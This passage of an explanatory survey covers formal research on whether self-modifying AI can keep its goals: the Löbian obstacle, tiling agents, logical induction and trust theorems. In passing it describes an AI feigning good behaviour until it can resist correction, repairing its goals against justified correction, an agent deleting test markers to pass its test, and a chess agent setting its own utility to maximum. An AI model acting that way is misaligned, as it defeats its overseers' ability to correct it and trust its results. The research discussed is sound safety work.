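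Goertzel thought the hardest problem was updating an AI's goals as the world changes while keeping their spirit. Yudkowsky and colleagues also worried about fixed goals, because an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. That AI would be harder to correct if it provably kept its goals.

### Why "provably friendly" misleads

In the 2013 essay, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people took it as a promise of complete safety. He gave examples from cryptography, where "provably secure" systems have failed in several ways.

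In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a certain large number. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the system's security depends on an assumption. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker can break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker chose. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of RSA, another encryption system, by studying the error messages it sent back. Other attackers have measured a computer's power consumption, which security proofs usually leave out.

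Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 a team published a "provably secure" digital signature system called OMS. Its four-page proof contained an error that nobody noticed, and two years later other researchers showed an easy way to break the system.

Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be completely certain of a specification of friendliness or of the reasoning based on it. He expected friendliness to be much harder to specify than security because it involves a lot of philosophy. Proofs could still give more confidence than testing alone. MIRI did not expect to verify a whole AI, and he suggested that perhaps only its top layer of control could be verified. Yet his summary of MIRI's message before its later change of strategy was much stronger: a design proved correct might work, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

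### Would an unproven design certainly fail?

Taken literally, this claim is false. A program that keeps its goals does so whether or not anybody has proved it. In Muehlhauser's own example, people have relied for decades on the difficulty of factoring, which is unproven. The blog post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* argues that any working AI would have to stray far from the idealised mathematics behind it. If every unproven part were fatal, as the claim implies, no real system could succeed.

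A more plausible version is that people are very unlikely to *find* a safe design without the discipline of having to prove it safe. Yudkowsky believed that most people who gave their own safety idea a 40% chance of working had not examined it closely enough to see why it would fail. In a 2008 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Yudkowsky called provably correct or provably non-catastrophic self-modification "the only way I can see". That judgment depended on the ideas available in 2008, and a better idea could change it.

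The argument from accumulating errors supports the claim only under certain conditions. With a thousand changes at a risk of one in a million each, the total risk is 0.1%. Near-certain failure requires far more changes or a much higher risk per change, and it requires that nobody can step in. Goertzel disputed these conditions in October 2010, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He agreed that the argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them. *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his list of those premises, which includes a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves itself and people have little hope of stopping it.

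If improvement is slower, people can inspect the AI between changes and restore an earlier version, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive allows. But Yudkowsky and colleagues warn that an unsafe AI might imitate good behaviour until it was powerful enough to stop. Inspections would then have to reveal the AI's goals, because people might see nothing to correct in its behaviour.

The AI might also repair its own goals. Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back*, written at a conference in 2026, studies systems that can rebuild a damaged goal from related memories and habits. Suppose each change moves the goals by at most one unit, and repair then removes half of the total drift. The drift after each repair is never more than one unit, even after a billion changes. If repair is too weak, the goals can disappear even though each change looks harmless. Even strong repair can fail after one change that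 is too large, so Goertzel also wants a check before each modification.

This is a real alternative to assuming that errors are independent and permanent, but Goertzel had not yet run the experiments that would measure it. In a 2020 post, he had found no known reason to expect an AI that starts with human-like goals to keep them as it repeatedly modifies itself. A reader of the 2026 essay also pointed out that a system with strong repair could treat a justified correction as damage and restore the old goal.

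The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a program can improve itself considerably without proofs. But it made only 80 changes in its main runs, its language model stayed fixed, and the agents could not edit the selection process. It therefore provides little evidence about whether goals would survive a million unrestricted changes. The agent that deleted the markers defeated the purpose of its test after only two changes.

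In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Omohundro claimed more cautiously that without a proof of safety, malicious AI systems are "very likely" to find weaknesses and exploit them. This argument does not depend on an AI modifying itself a million times, because an intelligent attacker looks for flaws on purpose. But a proof would not have stopped Bleichenbacher if the proof's model had left out the error messages.

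## Can an AI trust its own proofs? The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an AI may build a successor only after proving it safe, and the successor must obey the same rule. People can reason that the successor is safe because it will act only on proofs of safety and those proofs will be correct. The AI cannot reason this way, because its proof system, if consistent, cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

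In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. They wanted to design "tiling" agents, which approve successors very similar to themselves and with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats across generations. Without a way around the obstacle, an AI could not use proof to stop errors from building up over many rewrites of itself.

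### Löb's theorem

A proof system T that includes ordinary arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs, because formulas and proofs can be encoded as numbers. The formula □φ means "T proves φ", so □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". T "trusts itself" about φ if it proves □φ → φ.

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that T can do this only when it can already prove φ:

> If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

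In symbols, Löb's theorem is □(□φ → φ) → □φ. In the words of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. A consistent T does not prove it, so by Löb's theorem T does not prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. Since 0 = 1 is false, that formula is equivalent to "T never proves 0 = 1", which means T is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

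The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives an everyday version: "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", or □ψ → φ. Then:

1. If ψ is provable, so is □ψ → φ, because T proves the two equivalent.
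2. If ψ is provable, so is □ψ, because T can check the proof of ψ mechanically.
3. If both □ψ → φ and □ψ are provable, so is φ. Steps 1 to 3 together give □ψ → □φ, and T can carry out this whole argument itself.
4. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. So T proves □ψ → φ.
5. That formula is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. Since T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ.
7. From □ψ → φ (step 4) and □ψ (step 6), T proves φ.

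The argument works for any φ. Ahrenbach points out that the standard logics of knowledge have the same problem. They assume that whatever an agent knows is true, so an agent that can also form self-referential sentences can derive a contradiction. Ahrenbach avoids this by weakening the axioms, but a system that reasons with arithmetical proofs can't do the same, because steps 2 and 6 only require that a computer can check a finite proof. Limiting memory and speed doesn't remove the problem either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with such limits.

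### Why the agent cannot approve its successor

Suppose agent A₁ performs an action only if T proves the action safe. It considers building A₂, which uses the same system and the same rule but is better at finding plans. A₁ cannot predict every action A₂ will take; if it could, it would hardly need A₂. It therefore has to rely on a general argument:

1. A₂ will perform an action only if T proves that action safe.
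2. If T proves an action safe, it is safe.
3. So everything A₂ does will be safe.

A₁ can establish the first line by reading A₂'s program. The second line is □φ → φ, where φ is "this action is safe", and A₁ needs it for every action A₂ might consider. One such action is poisoning the water supply. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that poisoning the water supply is safe, then it is safe" only if T can prove that poisoning the water supply is safe. A₁ also can't show that T will never prove this, because that would prove T consistent. A₁ therefore has to reject A₂, even though A₂ is no more dangerous than A₁. It would have to reject an exact copy of itself for the same reason.

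The problem even affects an assistant that only searches for proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may perform a certain action once it has verified a statement A. Its assistant, which uses the same proof system, reports that it has proved A. This establishes that A is provable, but the machine cannot conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though the result is already known, so it can never act if the proof is astronomically long.

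Weaver's first repair is to let the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A. This isn't quite enough, because the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. It then may not act, even though either half alone would permit the action. Weaver therefore adds a notion of "assertible" statements, roughly those with a perfect justification. The enlarged system can prove that everything it proves is assertible, and the machine may act on assertible statements. But the system has no general rule that assertible statements are true, because such a rule would bring back a contradiction.

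A successor that acts by itself is harder to approve than an assistant, because A₁ has to endorse all of the successor's later judgments in advance. Weaver notes that forbidding the successor to act could avoid this problem. For a self-modifying AI, this could mean limiting which parts of its program it may rewrite.

### Descending trust

An agent cannot in general trust the proof system it uses, but it can trust a weaker one. Let T₀ be the usual axioms of arithmetic, T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) call this "descending trust" in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*.

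After a hundred generations, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve any successor of this kind. An AI that expects to make a million changes would need to start with at least a million levels. Each generation also has a weaker logic than its parent, although the purpose of self-improvement is to get better at reasoning.

Starting at an infinite level doesn't solve this. A system that combines all the finite levels can trust every one of them, but its first successor has to use one particular level, say the billionth, and each later successor has to use a lower one. Logicians have defined higher infinite levels, but every descending path through them ends after finitely many steps.

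Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore looked for endless chains in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's logic falls below a fixed strength. Weaver found their two constructions clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor", which was probably unavoidable. Weaver's own construction illustrates this with an endless sequence of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each exactly one larger than the next. We can satisfy the first thousand of these conditions by setting κ₁ to 1,000 and counting down. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all of them, because the sequence would eventually fall below zero. The conditions are still consistent, because any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them.

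### Parametric polymorphism

*Parametric polymorphism* replaces the countdown with a single unspecified number, κ, and requires one proof to work for every value of κ. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works for many types of data.

The proof system T gets the symbol κ and an extra rule: if κ is above zero and T proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1. An agent takes an action only if T proves that nothing harmful will happen in the next κ steps. Suppose the agent considers building a copy of itself, and building it takes one harmless step.

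- If κ is zero, no steps have to be safe, so there is nothing to prove.
- If κ is above zero, the copy will act only on proofs that its actions are safe for κ steps. By the extra rule, these actions really are safe for κ − 1 steps. Together with the harmless step of building the copy, this makes κ safe steps.

The agent can therefore approve the copy, and the copy can approve another in the same way without moving to a weaker system. Löb's theorem does not block this because T cannot prove that κ is above zero and so cannot derive the unconditional statement "if T proves φ, then φ is true".

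We can check from outside T that the extra rule is sound. When κ is zero, the rule has no effect, so everything T proves is true. The rule is therefore correct when κ is one, so everything T proves is true then too, and the same reasoning extends to every larger κ. The people who start the first agent can set κ to a billion and conclude that the chain is safe for a billion steps.

The method works less well when the goal is to achieve something. If the agent must get a button pressed within κ steps, it can never leave this to a successor, because κ might be zero. An agent that trusts its successors too readily has the opposite problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the "procrastination paradox". Each agent is satisfied that a later one will press the button, so none ever does.

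### Testing the logic in a proof program

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, then a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, tried to get such reasoning to work in software. In their 2015 paper *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, they used HOL4, a program that helps people write proofs in higher-order logic (HOL) and checks each step.

Fallenstein and Kumar worked with a copy of HOL defined inside HOL. Earlier research had proved that everything the inner copy proves is true under every interpretation that satisfies its axioms. They wrote a program that constructs one particular interpretation, in which a formula of the inner copy means the same as its counterpart in the outer system. If the inner copy proves φ, the outer system can then conclude that φ is true. The program has about 1,800 lines, plus around 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

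By Gödel's theorem, the outer system needs an assumption that the inner copy lacks. Here the assumption is that there is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. A collection of this size can contain an interpretation of everything in the inner copy. But the inner copy can't use the same assumption to trust a further copy inside itself, so trust still drops one level with each copy.

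Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the problem with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. If updates cannot change the proof checker or the replacement mechanism, the designers need to establish only once that the checker is sound and its logic can be trusted. If updates may change the replacement mechanism, each version has to trust the proofs that later versions will accept.

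For this case, they implemented *model polymorphism*. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Before installing v, the current version requires a proof that for every number t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v). To trust such a proof, the current version must assume t + 1 cardinals. But if every version it might install is safe for t updates, the current version is safe for t + 1. The extra cardinal matches the extra update, so every version can use the same requirement.

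The designers have to assume that there are t nested cardinals for every t. This would follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption but not an unusual one in set theory. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee could fail, but this risk doesn't grow with each update because all versions share the assumption.

### Botworld

Fallenstein and Kumar next tried to use this logic in an agent for Botworld, a simulated grid world where robots can build, inspect, destroy and program other robots. The agent was supposed to be able to rewrite itself into a provably safe agent with the same overall design. "Safe" might mean, for instance, that nobody destroys a particular robot.

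The agent consists of a *suggester*, which can be complicated and untrustworthy, and a *verifier*, which is simple. Each time the agent acts, the following happens:

1. The suggester receives the robot's observations and a default command. It returns another command and a proof that this command is no worse than the default.
2. The verifier checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the robot carries out the suggested command. Otherwise, it carries out the default.

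A poor suggester can make the robot useless, but it can't get a worse command past a sound verifier. But if the suggested command is to install a new agent, the proof has to cover everything that agent will later do based on its own proofs, so it runs into the Löbian obstacle.

By the time of a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, Kumar and Fallenstein had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the agent and part of a proof that the design was correct. The library for model polymorphism was unfinished. One difficulty was that the suggester's proofs had to include a copy of Botworld, the definition of utility and the machinery for model polymorphism, all written in the inner logic, and the running time of their 2015 software grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein also had to paste the suggester's code into the verifier's program, because verified methods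 for running a program supplied as data were still a research topic.

Their slides conclude that a self-improving Botworld agent "looks possible, but with more effort than anticipated". Kumar estimated that it would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into prerequisites such as CakeML, a programming language with a verified implementation. AI agents can now write machine-checked proofs, so the remaining work would probably take people less time today.

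They also called proofs about AI systems premature because it was still unclear what to prove. The last slide has the line "Specifications Needed!" Botworld avoids this problem because its rules are known exactly and its designers can choose a simple goal. A finished agent would have shown that the logic works in software, but little about how to specify safe behaviour outside Botworld's grid.

### Would a real AI run into the obstacle?

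When he presented the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that its content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The paper used a logic that suits the inside of a computer chip much better than the world outside. He compared the work to figuring out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Solving that problem doesn't produce a practical chess program, but someone who can't solve even that is confused about chess.

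The results also covered little of what an agent does under uncertainty. According to *Embedded Agency*, they apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for any action above a threshold rather than looking for the best one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended them to probabilities only crudely. New facts can make a probable conclusion improbable, but they don't invalidate a valid proof.

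One reader objected that the paper's model of AI was one among perhaps ten billion equally plausible ones. The reader argued that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, and nobody would expect a paper on keeping China's GDP from falling to make AI safe. The reply was that a first formal model lets researchers say exactly what it cannot do, much as AIXI had helped its critics state their objections. That is a good reason to study the model, but it doesn't show that a real AI would face the same difficulty.

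A critic with experience in program verification objected more specifically, in an online discussion of MIRI's research, that an AI does not have to judge every possible modification, as with Rice's theorem. It could choose changes it can check by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, or demand a proof of safety with each change. Engineers had used such methods successfully on fairly complex programs, and the critic knew of no concrete case in which the Löbian obstacle had stopped them.

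A defender of MIRI's work answered that the problem arose from demanding a proof with each change. Present-day verification examines what a particular program does, showing, for example, that a loop must end because a counter falls by one each time and the loop stops at zero. But nobody can examine the millionth AI in a chain this way before starting the first, because a much more intelligent AI will design it using principles nobody yet knows. One has to argue instead that each AI builds only safe successors, and the AIs in the chain have to make the same argument. The defender admitted that he could not describe a realistic AI that ran into the obstacle, since nobody could yet describe a realistic AI of this kind.

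Another participant imagined an AI that bakes cakes in a box containing a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module blocks every action that might press the button. If the AI tries to replace a slow sorting routine in its own code with a faster one, would the module really have to block the change?

An AI would not have to trust its own logic to approve a change if it could compare the new program with the existing one. If it can prove that a new sorting routine puts every list in the same order as the old one, it knows that the replacement leaves its decisions the same. Milawa, a proof checker that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, uses a similar test. It accepts a replacement for itself only with a proof that the new version will prove only what the old one could. Many useful changes could pass such tests, but a successor that makes new kinds of decisions could not.

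Designers can also keep the verifier fixed, as in the simpler version of the operating system, or a few parts, as Goertzel proposed. The obstacle is therefore most serious for an AI that relies on formal proofs, lets its successors act on proofs it has never seen, and may replace even its verifier. Yudkowsky had this sort of AI in mind, but it is much less clear that anyone has to build one.

The two main participants eventually agreed on where they differed. People do not reason with formal proofs and do not seem to run into Löb's theorem. The critic thought it likely that some other kind of reasoning would also avoid the theorem and be reliable enough for safe self-modification. The defender doubted this. He imagined a computer copy of a person's brain making billions of changes to itself, and thought that with ordinary careful reasoning its values would drift unless the copy became so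 cautious that it stopped making changes.

Later work gives the critic some support. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* finds it plausible that a system based on heuristic arguments could trust itself, though nobody had yet built one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, rather than exact self-verification. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. But none of this shows that the confidence gained would be high enough for billions of changes.

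### Payor's chocolate problem

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, May 2025) showed that a small change to the definition of a good successor can avoid the obstacle in a simple case. In this case, a program may be asked whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. It should accept the chocolate, and it should accept many different successors, as long as every program in every resulting chain accepts the chocolate.

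The obvious definition is that a program is good if it accepts chocolate and so does every program in any chain of successors that can follow from it. The first bot accepts chocolate, and accepts a successor if it can prove the successor good. To accept itself as a successor, it would have to prove that any program it can prove good really is good. For a program that refuses chocolate, this means proving "if I can prove this program good, then it is good". That program is clearly not good, so the bot would be proving its own logic consistent, which it cannot do.

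Payor's new definition is that a program is good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good, in this same sense. The definition refers to itself, but only within a statement about what is provable, so the construction used for Löb's sentence ψ makes it legitimate. The new bot accepts a successor exactly when it can prove the successor good under the new definition. It can show that it is good itself in two steps:

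- It accepts chocolate, because its program makes it do so.
- Every successor it accepts is provably good, because it accepts only successors that it can prove good.

The second step is true almost by definition, so the bot can accept a copy of itself. It also accepts the first bot and every successor the first bot would accept.

The new definition is easier to satisfy because the bot only has to prove that any successor it accepts will be *provably* good. It can't go on to prove that the successor will actually take the chocolate. People have to draw that conclusion themselves, by trusting the bot's logic. If they do, they can conclude that the first successor takes the chocolate and accepts only provably good successors, then that the second does too, and so on along the chain.

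The trick is also brittle. A program that accepts a successor once it has proved that a proof of the successor's goodness *exists* is just as safe if the logic is sound. But Payor's bot rejects this program, because accepting it would require the bot to move from "I can prove that a proof exists" to "a proof exists", which again requires it to trust its own proofs. *Working through a small tiling result* describes the basic idea as at least 13 years old and the fix as specific to this kind of problem. Payor hoped that a better theory of how systems reason about their own proofs would make such hand-made adjustments unnecessary.

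## From proof to probability: logical induction and later trust results

The Löbian obstacle affects agents that act only on proofs. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that is merely very confident in its future judgments might avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit him with this observation in *Understanding Trust* (2025), but note that he did not prove that any such agent would tile. To prove that, researchers needed a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the reasoner's own beliefs.

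### The probability of a digit of pi

Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of pi might sensibly give a 10% probability that it is a 7, but standard probability theory does not allow that answer. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic alone, so in the logician's sense "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the probability must be zero.

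The theory thus describes a "logically omniscient" reasoner, one that has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. The theory handles uncertainty about a coin toss well, because only looking at the coin can settle that. Uncertainty about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, which a reasoner can reduce just by thinking. An AI considering a smarter successor has a lot of logical uncertainty, since it may know the successor's whole program and still not know what the program will do.

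Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues dealt with self-reference in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Let G be the sentence "the reasoner's probability for G is below 50%". A reasoner that knows it gives G 30% can see that G is true and should give it 100%. If it knows it gives G 70%, it can see that G is false and should give it 0%. They avoid this problem by letting the reasoner know its own probabilities to any finite precision, but never exactly. It can then give G exactly 50%, because it can be certain that this probability lies between, for example, 49.99% and 50.01%, but can never tell whether it is below 50%. They proved that consistent probabilities like these exist, but no computer can calculate them.

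### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that a computer can run, at least in principle, for estimating which logical sentences are true. In the paper's setup, a slow process publishes theorems day by day. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to judge the other sentences, preferably long before their proofs appear.

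Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Traders, which are simple programs, buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is "efficiently computable" if the time it takes to choose its orders on day n grows at most polynomially, for instance in proportion to n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ.

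A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices.

This one condition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. Suppose that "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" both cost 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and pay out at most $1, because the program cannot do both. If the same mispricing kept occurring with other programs, the trader could make at least 20 cents each time without risk. Or suppose that "the nth digit of pi is a 7" costs 30 cents for every large n. A trader that sells these shares has to pay out a dollar on about one in ten, so it makes 20 cents per share on average. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient program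 can predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that researchers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. This is good evidence that resistance to exploitation captures something important about reasoning.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

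The prices must be set so that traders can't exploit them, but the traders' orders depend on the prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise would make money at any price. The definition therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between.

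Every day, the algorithm does roughly the following:

1. It adds more traders from a list of all the efficient ones to those it already considers.
2. It combines their orders into the orders of a single "supertrader", with limits on how much each trader can lose.
3. It searches for prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain from trading, and adopts them.

If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the supertrader would eventually profit too. The prices prevent the supertrader from profiting, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

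### What a logical inductor believes about itself

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's probabilities for statements about its own probabilities become accurate over time. If its probability for a sentence lies between 60% and 70%, it eventually assigns a probability near 100% to the statement that this is so. For the sentence about its own price, its probability approaches 50%, much as in the 2013 solution.

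"Logical Induction" also proved two results about trust. First, the inductor's probability for a sentence today is approximately the average of the probabilities it expects to have on a chosen later day. If it expected to be more confident next week, it would already be more confident now. Second, when the inductor considers only the cases in which its later probability for a sentence will be above 90%, it already gives the sentence a probability of at least about 90%.

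The second result is a probabilistic version of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof system. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the shorter paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), describes logical inductors as placing "strong trust in their own reasoning process".

Gödel's limit still applies. An inductor that learns from the theorems of arithmetic never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent, because those theorems don't settle the question. But it becomes almost certain that no proof of a contradiction exists below a given length, and this length can grow extremely fast from day to day. That may be nearly as useful as certainty about consistency for a machine that will only ever read finite proofs.

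### Why this is not a safety guarantee

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. So a logical inductor could be certain for its first billion days that a faulty braking program always stops the train, and every theorem would still hold. They know some bounds on how fast their algorithm learns, but call them poor.

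The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it has to find prices that satisfy a growing number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also spreads its effort over sentences of every kind instead of concentrating on questions that matter for a decision.

A logical inductor has beliefs but no goals, and it doesn't act. An agent that wanted to poison the water supply could hold accurate beliefs about poisons, trust them, and use them to do it. To prove anything about safety, researchers had to connect the beliefs to a rule for choosing actions and show that the agent would keep using that rule.

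### What blocked the step to decisions

An obvious design is an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected utility of each available action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Sam Eisenstat found a limited tiling result for such an agent. The agent chooses between two actions every day, forever, and a known formula converts the whole sequence of choices into a utility. Under certain assumptions, the agent eventually stops expecting to gain by handing its next few choices to another program.

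The proof works only if the agent can calculate in advance what the other program will do. That excludes programs that respond to their surroundings or to the agent's later beliefs, and therefore almost any successor worth building.

The result also covers only a fixed number of steps, because small doubts add up over a long plan. A swimmer would certainly reach a distant island if she swam steadily, but if she doubts at every stroke that she will carry on, she may reasonably stay on the beach, even though the island is better. Similarly, an agent can distrust its own long plans and prefer a program that is certain to keep going.

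An agent also gets no evidence about actions it never takes. If it wrongly believes that rewriting its program would be a great improvement, it may discover the mistake only after the rewrite, when the new program controls its actions.

Eisenstat's setting avoids part of this difficulty because the agent can use the formula to calculate what a different choice would have achieved. But a formula that depends only on actions can't represent someone who predicts the agent and reacts to the prediction. The agent could instead estimate its utility *given that* it takes a particular series of actions, which means dividing by the probability of that series. If that probability is one in a million, an error of one in a million in the numerator can change the estimate from 0 to 1, the whole range of possible utilities.

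### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

Abram Demski, who continued this work, lost interest in agents that must prove each action safe and turned to agents that maximise expected utility. He wants tiling results even for AI systems that are not meant to rewrite themselves, because if an AI would remove its safeguards given the chance, its operators have to make sure it never gets one.

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two can be the same agent at different times, or a person and an AI.

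Many ordinary agents don't trust themselves in this sense. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. An agent that pays gains $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Before the toss, this agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

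Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. An updateless agent pays the $10 without having to rewrite itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues sketch proofs of three theorems about such agents.

In the first, the agent chooses its policy for every situation it might meet in a single decision. The theorem assumes "fairness", meaning that utility depends only on how the agent behaves, not on how it arrives at that behaviour. A policy in which the agent rewrites itself therefore has the same utility as one that produces the same behaviour without a rewrite, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The result hardly involves trust, because the agent leaves no decision to its later self.

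The other two theorems concern a version of UDT that chooses one action at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and must press again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red both times, and it would gain from being rewritten to press green. The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming, in effect, that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

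The third theorem comes closer to real trust. Suppose that in the morning an agent considers rewriting itself so that it will take the train home that evening.

1. By a fairness assumption, the rewrite is worth exactly as much as leaving the program alone and taking the train anyway.
2. That is worth no more than leaving the program alone and doing whatever is best in the evening.
3. The agent knows that its program will choose whatever is best by its own standard.
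4. So the rewrite is no better than leaving the program alone.

The agent only needs to know the rule it will use to decide whether to take the train, not what it will decide.

The assumptions are still severe. The theorem assumes that a rewrite changes the agent's response to only one situation, that it doesn't trigger another rewrite, and that no coordination traps exist. Step 3 also requires the agent to know how much its best evening action will be worth before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Such an agent comes close to logical omniscience, which real reasoners lack.

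Even with all these assumptions, the theorem rules out only a *strict* preference for rewriting, so an indifferent agent might still do it. Like the Gödel machine's theorem, it applies to agents with terrible goals as well as good ones.

### Attempts to remove omniscience

Logical induction was the natural way to make these agents more realistic, but it fits badly with updateless decision theory (UDT). An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to at the start, so if it used logical induction, it would act on its earliest beliefs, which are its least informed and can be almost anything.

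A second difficulty is that, to plan for what it may believe later, the agent needs probabilities for complete descriptions of its possible beliefs. At any given time, such a description is much longer than any sentence to which the inductor has yet given a probability. Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem, though they expect even that theorem to be "woefully unrealistic".

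Demski's second paper, *Communication & Trust*, followed in September 2025. The first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are certain. The second allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its processor by falling over as well as by editing its code. Demski calls the second paper "an incremental improvement" in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026).

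Ed, a mathematics PhD student who was not part of Demski's team, tried to remove omniscience from the third theorem in *Tiling Without Omniscience*. His agent may misjudge how good its future choices will be, but it learns from experience. He argues that its preference for rewriting itself, averaged over time, then shrinks to zero. But an average allows exceptions, so an agent that wanted to rewrite itself on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy the result, and a single bad rewrite might cause a disaster. The result also requires either special assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related or an agent that tries every ordinary combination of actions infinitely often, which is a poor safety policy if some actions are irreversible.

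Demski has since given the search for a perfect decision theory a lower priority. UDT needs a fixed set of starting beliefs, which he considers a serious drawback when a person and an AI may not even share the same concepts. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, he now studies two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress. He wants to know when the first should trust the second. Another MATS profile describes "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another, and proposes starting with the simpler but still difficult case of an agent that trusts itself.

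## Theorems about shutdown and self-modification in idealised agents

Demski's work deals with agents that may not trust their own later reasoning. Other researchers set this difficulty aside and studied agents that always find the action with the highest expected utility. They proved theorems about whether such an agent would rewrite its goals or let people switch it off, which Omohundro had addressed only informally with his chess robot.

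### Three ways to judge a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that at each step chooses both an ordinary action and the utility function it will use from then on. In the paper's example, the agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to the maximum of 1, whatever happens on the board.

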